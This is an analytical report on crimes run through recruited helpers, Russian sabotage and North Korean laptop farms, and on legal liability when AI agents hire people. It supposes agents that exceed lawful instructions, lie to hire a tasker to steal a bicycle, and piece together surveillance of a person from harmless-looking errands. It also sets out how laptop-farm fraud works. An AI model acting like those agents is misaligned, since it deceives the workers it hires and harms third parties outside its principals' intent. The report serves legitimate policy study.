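European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly, reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026), Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Incidents multiplied over the same period, so the expulsions did not stop Russia from acting in Europe.

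In the latest count, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, recorded 16 per cent more sabotage in the year to September 2026 than in the year before, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents with explosives from four to 11. The IISS also gives these as shares of all recorded incidents, which implies that the total, including incidents other than sabotage, fell from about 100 to about 90. Dragonfly counted 194 incidents in the first eight months of 2026 alone, but over a third of those involved stray military drones.

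Unskilled recruits are by far the largest group involved. They are often criminals or vulnerable people whom Russia finds online, and some don't know what is in the packages they carry. Russia still uses its own officers for highly skilled operations against important targets, which suggests limits to what it can get strangers to do. The campaign has failed in its main aim, since European countries have not significantly cut their military aid to Ukraine.

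### Why a remote worker needs an address

North Korea earns money by getting its programmers hired abroad under false names. They can do all the programming from another country, as an AI agent could, but an American employer expects three things they don't have.

The employer must check that a new employee may work in the United States and must report the wages to the tax authorities, so it needs a real identity. It also needs a US address to send a laptop to, and it expects that laptop to connect to its network from an American internet connection. The programmers therefore use a real American's name, usually stolen, and have the laptop sent to a helper, who keeps it switched on and connected at home while the programmer controls it from abroad. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

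Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona that helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer, using 68 stolen identities. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the case. Chapman labelled each laptop with the company and the stolen identity. She received wages into her own accounts, forged signatures on payroll cheques and sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. The workers also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, but mostly failed.

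Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home in October 2023, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She also had to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025). Her fees came to about 1 per cent of the scheme's income, or about $570 for each company.

Chapman claimed she helped unwittingly, according to an earlier Fortune article (2025), but she pleaded guilty to charges of fraud, identity theft and money laundering. A helper may know that a job is dishonest without knowing which government it benefits.

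Kejia Wang, from New Jersey, knew more about the scheme he was helping. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that he travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss it, and met a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He supervised at least five other helpers, who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. Some connected the laptops to devices that relay screen, keyboard and mouse signals, so that someone abroad could operate them. In April 2026 the department announced sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for another helper, Zhenxing Wang. The scheme had brought in over $5 million, and the American helpers received nearly $700,000 of it. Their share of about 14 per cent was much larger than Chapman's, perhaps because the two men also set up shell companies to handle the money.

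Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

The organisers keep finding new kinds of help. The FBI says that they look for Americans under financial stress and pose as, for example, Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. To get past employers' physical checks, they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend job interviews, and even provide fingerprints and urine samples. They also pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the programming itself.

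### Who gets caught

In both campaigns, most of the people imprisoned lived where the crime took place. British courts jailed six people connected with the Leyton fire, but nobody behind the Privet Bot account. Eight other defendants in the Wang case were still at large when the two men were sentenced. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in another North Korean case but only two arrests, both of Americans.

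Identifying an organiser abroad doesn't necessarily lead to an arrest. The US Treasury has imposed sanctions on Kim Ki Hyok, whom it identified as the leader of a group of North Korean IT workers in Russia (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*), but Russia is unlikely to hand him over.

Location protects these organisers more than rank does. Earl and Kejia Wang managed other people and received the longest sentences in their cases. Middlemen abroad can also be caught if the country they are in cooperates. The Insider reports that Turkey detained 85 gang members in October 2026 over a Russian-ordered arson attack on a Starlink station in Poland.

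Helpers are also easy to replace. The day after the Leyton fire, Earl was asking about people to burn a warehouse in the Czech Republic. Long prison sentences may deter some recruits, but a person who doesn't know that a job is for Wagner won't expect one. The judge treated the fire as connected to terrorism even for the men who had not known its purpose.

Arrest figures overstate police success because one case can involve several arrests. Dragonfly counted 69 arrests across 210 incidents in Germany, France and the United Kingdom between January 2022 and August 2026. Eight people stood trial or pleaded guilty over the Leyton fire and the plans that followed. If every case involved eight arrests, 69 arrests would cover only about nine incidents. The Baltic states made more arrests per incident, with 89 across 100 incidents, while Finland and Bulgaria made none despite 24 incidents each. The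 rates differ partly because incidents involving drones, ships and computers have not led to arrests.

The record also leaves out undiscovered plots. The Chapman case, the Wang case and the one announced in October 2026 involved about $25 million in total, over several years. The US Treasury estimates that all such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Other cases have reached court, but most of the money probably came from laptops that no investigator has found.

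Relying on local helpers seems to expose a crime quickly when it leaves obvious damage, but slowly when it looks like somebody doing a normal job. Police made their first arrest over the Leyton fire within three weeks, whereas prosecutors say that the two Americans arrested in October in the laptop case had been helping since 2019.

Court records also can't show how often people refuse. Someone who reads Privet Bot's advertisement and ignores it leaves no trace, and neither does a plot that fails because nobody will take part.

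### An AI in the organiser's place

Privet Bot's known part in the Leyton fire was to send messages and a cryptocurrency payment. An AI agent with a Telegram account and some money could have done the same, and Earl might not have noticed. The judge describes Privet Bot and Lucky Strike as two profiles, while the police describe them as two names on one account, so it is unclear how many people Earl was talking to. An agent would lack Wagner's reputation, which helped convince Earl that he was involved in something important, but it could pretend to be Wagner.

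The laptop farms are an even closer comparison, because an agent that took remote jobs under false names would need the same help. If it ran 10,000 copies to do 10,000 jobs, somebody would have to house 10,000 laptops. That would take about 110 homes with 90 laptops each, as in Chapman's case, or more than 2,000 homes at the average found in the Texas raids, which was fewer than five devices per home. Smaller farms are harder to spot, but they require more people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

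The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, but it can't have deterred Privet Bot much either. It still matters to the helpers, and to the agent's principal if the police can reach that person. An agent also has no officers of its own to send when a job is too difficult for strangers.

Russia and North Korea shelter the organisers of these crimes. No country has a similar reason to protect an agent for its own sake, so police who find the computers it runs on can usually seize them or have them switched off. An agent that works for a hostile government, or runs on servers in that government's territory, would have the same protection as Privet Bot.

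The biggest difference between crimes directed by people and those directed by AI agents may be the records they leave. Earl told Evans to delete messages, and police never recovered much of what the two had written. On Telegram, deleting a message from a secret chat removes it for both people. If an agent uses a commercial model, the provider may have the whole plan in writing, along with the names of everyone the agent has hired. If Privet Bot had been such an agent, Earl's phone might have led detectives to the provider, and from there to the principal and the other helpers. Detectives could not follow that route if the principal ran the model on a private machine.

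## Who answers for work an AI commissions

Even if detectives traced everyone connected with a job an AI agent commissioned, a court might be unable to convict any of them. Dylan Earl's recruits knew they were burning down a building, but an agent could arrange a crime that no person intended, because its principal had asked for something lawful and its helpers saw only a harmless errand. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how criminal law, mainly English law, would deal with such cases.

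### Intent and innocent agents

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Someone who takes a stranger's coat by mistake, for example, isn't guilty of theft. The prosecution usually has to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness. In English law, recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

A person who plans or encourages a crime is an accessory, and a court can punish an accessory in the same way as the person who carried it out. To be liable, an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime and must know the essential facts. Accessories don't have to know the law, so a driver who takes armed men to a bank can't plead that driving them seemed legal.

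Lawyers call a helper who doesn't know the facts an innocent agent. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

This principle moves the blame from the helper to the organiser. But an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent, so there may be nobody to blame if the agent came up with the crime by itself. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers could not foresee their behaviour.

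In the English case *R v Chail* (2023), the defendant had told an AI companion on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since a few approving words can be enough. But there was no responsibility gap, because Chail knew what he was doing and the court could punish him.

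### One stolen bicycle

In Krook's first scenario, an agent goes beyond a lawful instruction. For example, a user asks it to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise its meetings.

A smaller crime makes it easier to see who is responsible. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a good second-hand bicycle as cheaply as possible. In a street photograph, the agent sees one chained up outside a house. It claims to have lost the key to the lock and offers $40 on RentAHuman to anyone who will cut it and take the bicycle to a storage locker. A tasker does the job in broad daylight.

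Nobody has committed theft, although the owner has lost the bicycle. The customer never intended a theft, so is not guilty of one, though that could change if the customer learned the truth and kept the bicycle. The developer didn't intend it either, and carelessness is not enough for theft. The tasker honestly believed that the owner had asked for help. The platform carried an ordinary advertisement and held the payment.

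Krook considers the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker in each scenario, but not the platform. This omission is serious because a platform could notice that one account had reported losing 30 keys in a week.

In another scenario, nobody can identify the user, who may have used a false account or run the model on a private machine. The police can't tell whether the user wanted a stolen bicycle or the agent went too far. The developer can suggest that the user removed the model's safeguards, and there may be no record to disprove it. The tasker, whose face is on the doorbell camera, is the only suspect. Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to hold such a person responsible. The agent's messages to the tasker might be the best evidence of what the user wanted.

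The scenario with a team of agents is even harder to investigate. One agent might look for bicycles, another write the advertisements and a third make the payments, while different taskers photograph streets, cut locks and drive the van. If the user told the team to steal, the user is guilty and any taskers who didn't know are innocent agents. If the user only asked for a supply of cheap bicycles, the crime may have emerged from the agents' dealings with each other. Krook notes that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. The team's agents may also run on models from several companies, each of which can blame the others.

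Krook assesses four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. These totals overstate the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which no court can convict in any scenario. People and companies escape liability in only four of their 15 outcomes. A prosecutor also needs only one guilty party for each crime.

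The owner may have a claim in civil law even if nobody has committed a crime. In England, a person who takes someone else's property can owe its value even if they took it by honest mistake. If the bicycle was worth $600, the tasker might have to pay the owner $600 after earning $40 for the job.

### Would strict liability make taskers careful?

Under strict liability, a person can be liable without intending harm or being careless. Krook proposes it for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who may have to pay for the damage if the animal escapes. He also suggests making it a crime to deliberately bypass a model's safeguards, and judging a company's state of mind by its systems and policies, as Australian courts can.

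Some users would be liable for recklessness even without strict liability. A user who knew that an agent had stolen before, and still gave it money without supervising it, would be taking an unreasonable risk. Krook doubts that people can supervise agents closely, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions in a row. But an agent hires people much less often than it opens web pages, so a user could reasonably approve each job before the agent posts it.

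The proposal is weakest for taskers. If one errand in 1,000 is part of a crime, the police trace every case, and the tasker's fine is $5,000, the average penalty is $5 per errand, a fifth of RentAHuman's median bounty of $25 in February. If the criminal errands look like all the others, careful taskers will be fined as often as careless ones. The fine would work like a tax on errands, and the people most likely to keep doing them would be those who hadn't heard of it or badly needed the money.

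Krook's best argument for strict liability is that it encourages vigilance, as it does in chemical manufacturing. But a tasker can't inspect the plan behind an errand the way a manufacturer can inspect its own pipes. Taskers might learn to prefer customers with verified identities, which would give platforms a reason to verify more of them. However, so many people compete for each job that a tasker can't demand much.

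Strict liability could also discourage taskers from coming forward. A tasker who hears that the bicycle was stolen can now take the agent's messages to the police. If taking part were an offence in itself, the tasker would have to confess to it to report the theft. In the case of the anonymous user, a tasker who stayed silent for this reason would deprive the police of their best lead.

Krook is more moderate about taskers' own responsibility than in his overall proposal. He suggests that courts may come to expect reasonable care from taskers, so that a person who accepted a huge money transfer from an agent without asking questions would be negligent. This would work well in the bicycle case, because a tasker could ask for a receipt or an old photograph of the customer with the bicycle before cutting the lock.

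Reasonable care doesn't help when every errand looks innocent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes an agent that must learn a person's daily routine. It pays one worker to confirm when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers follows anyone, and only the agent and its principal have all the information.

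If the jobs came from one account, a legal duty on the platform to compare them would do more good than a duty on each tasker to guess. RentAHuman can already apply rules to its users. The lawyer who wrote the commentary signed up from Iran and learned during registration that bounties were not available there.

### Bills aimed at developers

American politicians are focusing on developers and users. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts say American law may not cover rogue agents.

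The SAFE AI Act would fill part of that gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The present Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to pursue it in the next one.

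The text may also change. When the sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments. According to the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the legislation would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules. The announcement does not mention liability to third parties.

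If the draft became law, the bicycle's owner might have a claim against the developer, because the owner is a third party and nobody intended the agent to place the advertisement. A court would first have to decide whether a tasker's theft counts as an action by the model. The developer could reasonably object that it has no control over what taskers do, though this one used the bolt cutters only because the agent lied.

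Other proposals are narrower or less developed. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It is aimed at cases like the Medicare breach and would not help the bicycle's owner. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems, so that people could sue over a defective design or a missing warning, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

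The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state law that treats users in almost the opposite way to Krook's proposal. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, exempt end users and the businesses that deploy the models, and cancel contracts that pass the developer's liability to someone else. A second model law from the institute would let victims pursue developers, distributors and deployers together, with each one's share of liability depending on its contribution to the harm.

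Strict liability makes more sense for developers than for taskers. Developers can't prevent every crime either, and Krook acknowledges that people still get past models' safeguards after many years of research. But a developer can test a model before release, monitor it afterwards and spread the cost of claims over millions of customers. Exempting users goes too far, however, since they decide how much money and freedom to give the agent.

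The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and some politicians want a replacement, as Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, do cover software. But they compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they may not cover the theft of a bicycle if the thief doesn't damage it.

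### Who employs the tasker

Taskers may need to make a claim, for instance if they get hurt or aren't paid. The baristas in Stockholm could turn to Andon Labs, which formally employs them. For taskers on RentAHuman, JURIST suggests that the other party to the contract could be the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. It argues that no contract or labour law was written for this arrangement.

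The commentary overstates the problem for contracts. Nearly every American state, including California, has adopted a 1999 model law under which an "electronic agent" can make a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The contract normally binds whoever uses the program, just as an online shop must honour orders that its website accepts. On RentAHuman, that would usually be the account's owner.

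Whether the worker is an employee is harder to settle, and it matters because employers generally have to pay a minimum wage and insure staff against injuries at work. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. It cites a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes and fares. The court classed the drivers as "workers", who have fewer rights than employees, and JURIST notes that later rulings in Amsterdam and France favoured Uber.

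The EU's directive on platform work partly supports JURIST's argument. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, national law must presume the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

However, the directive was written with companies like Uber in mind, whose own software assigns the work. On RentAHuman, the customer's agent chooses the worker and writes the instructions, so the platform could argue that it controls very little. The presumption doesn't apply to the customer, who would be an employer only under a country's ordinary rules.

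Under California's rules, a customer more easily counts as an employer. A business must treat a worker as an employee unless it can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. Exact instructions affect only the first condition. If a shoe company pays a student $25 to photograph a shopfront, the work is outside its usual business, but the student probably has no photography business, so the company could be the student's employer.

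California makes an exception for agencies that connect customers with people who run errands, if the agencies meet conditions such as letting workers turn down jobs. Courts apply an older, more flexible test to those agencies. The exception covers the worker's relationship with the agency, so it might protect RentAHuman but not the shoe company. A court could decide all this without any new law on AI, as long as the tasker could find out whose agent commissioned the work.

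### A number plate for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual running copies of AI systems, much as each aircraft has one. People dealing with a copy could then look up, for example, whether it had a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought identifiers would be most useful when an AI system makes payments or contacts real people, both of which an agent does when it hires a tasker.

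*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, suggests tying agents to the legal identities of the people or companies responsible for them, perhaps through existing login systems. It also proposes ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. Payments are fairly easy to reverse, but some physical work, such as cutting a lock, can't be undone.

For hired work, an identifier could work like a car's number plate. The advertisement would state that an AI agent had posted it, show the agent's code, and confirm that someone had checked the principal's identity. The tasker would not see the principal's name, but could give the code to the police or a court, who could get the name from the platform. The advertisement could also show how many similar jobs the account had posted, which would be more useful than the principal's name to a tasker hired to cut a lock.

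The platform could enforce this rule by rejecting jobs without a valid code, and payment companies could refuse to release the money. Neither earns anything from a rejected job, so a regulator would have to inspect them and fine those that ignored it.

Krook objects that punishing an identifier achieves little if the user can get another one. This is a good objection to free identifiers that anybody can create, but a ban could follow the principal if every new identifier were linked to the same verified person. Krook also discusses a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to group all of a principal's agents into an "A-corp", a kind of company that could sign contracts and pay fines. It would stay responsible for its agents however often they were copied or merged. But the owner of a stolen bicycle would gain nothing from suing an A-corp with an empty account, so A-corps would need a compulsory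 deposit or insurance.

Privacy is a harder problem. A customer may have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example when paying someone to collect belongings from a violent former partner's home. Keeping names out of the advertisements would help, but the platform would still hold a record of who commissioned which errands, and hackers could steal it.

Determined criminals would also find ways around the check. Someone could register agents under stolen names, as Christina Chapman's laptop farm did with remote workers. An agent using its owner's login could pass as a human customer. A platform could close that loophole by checking everyone who pays for a job, but then ordinary people could no longer hire help there anonymously.
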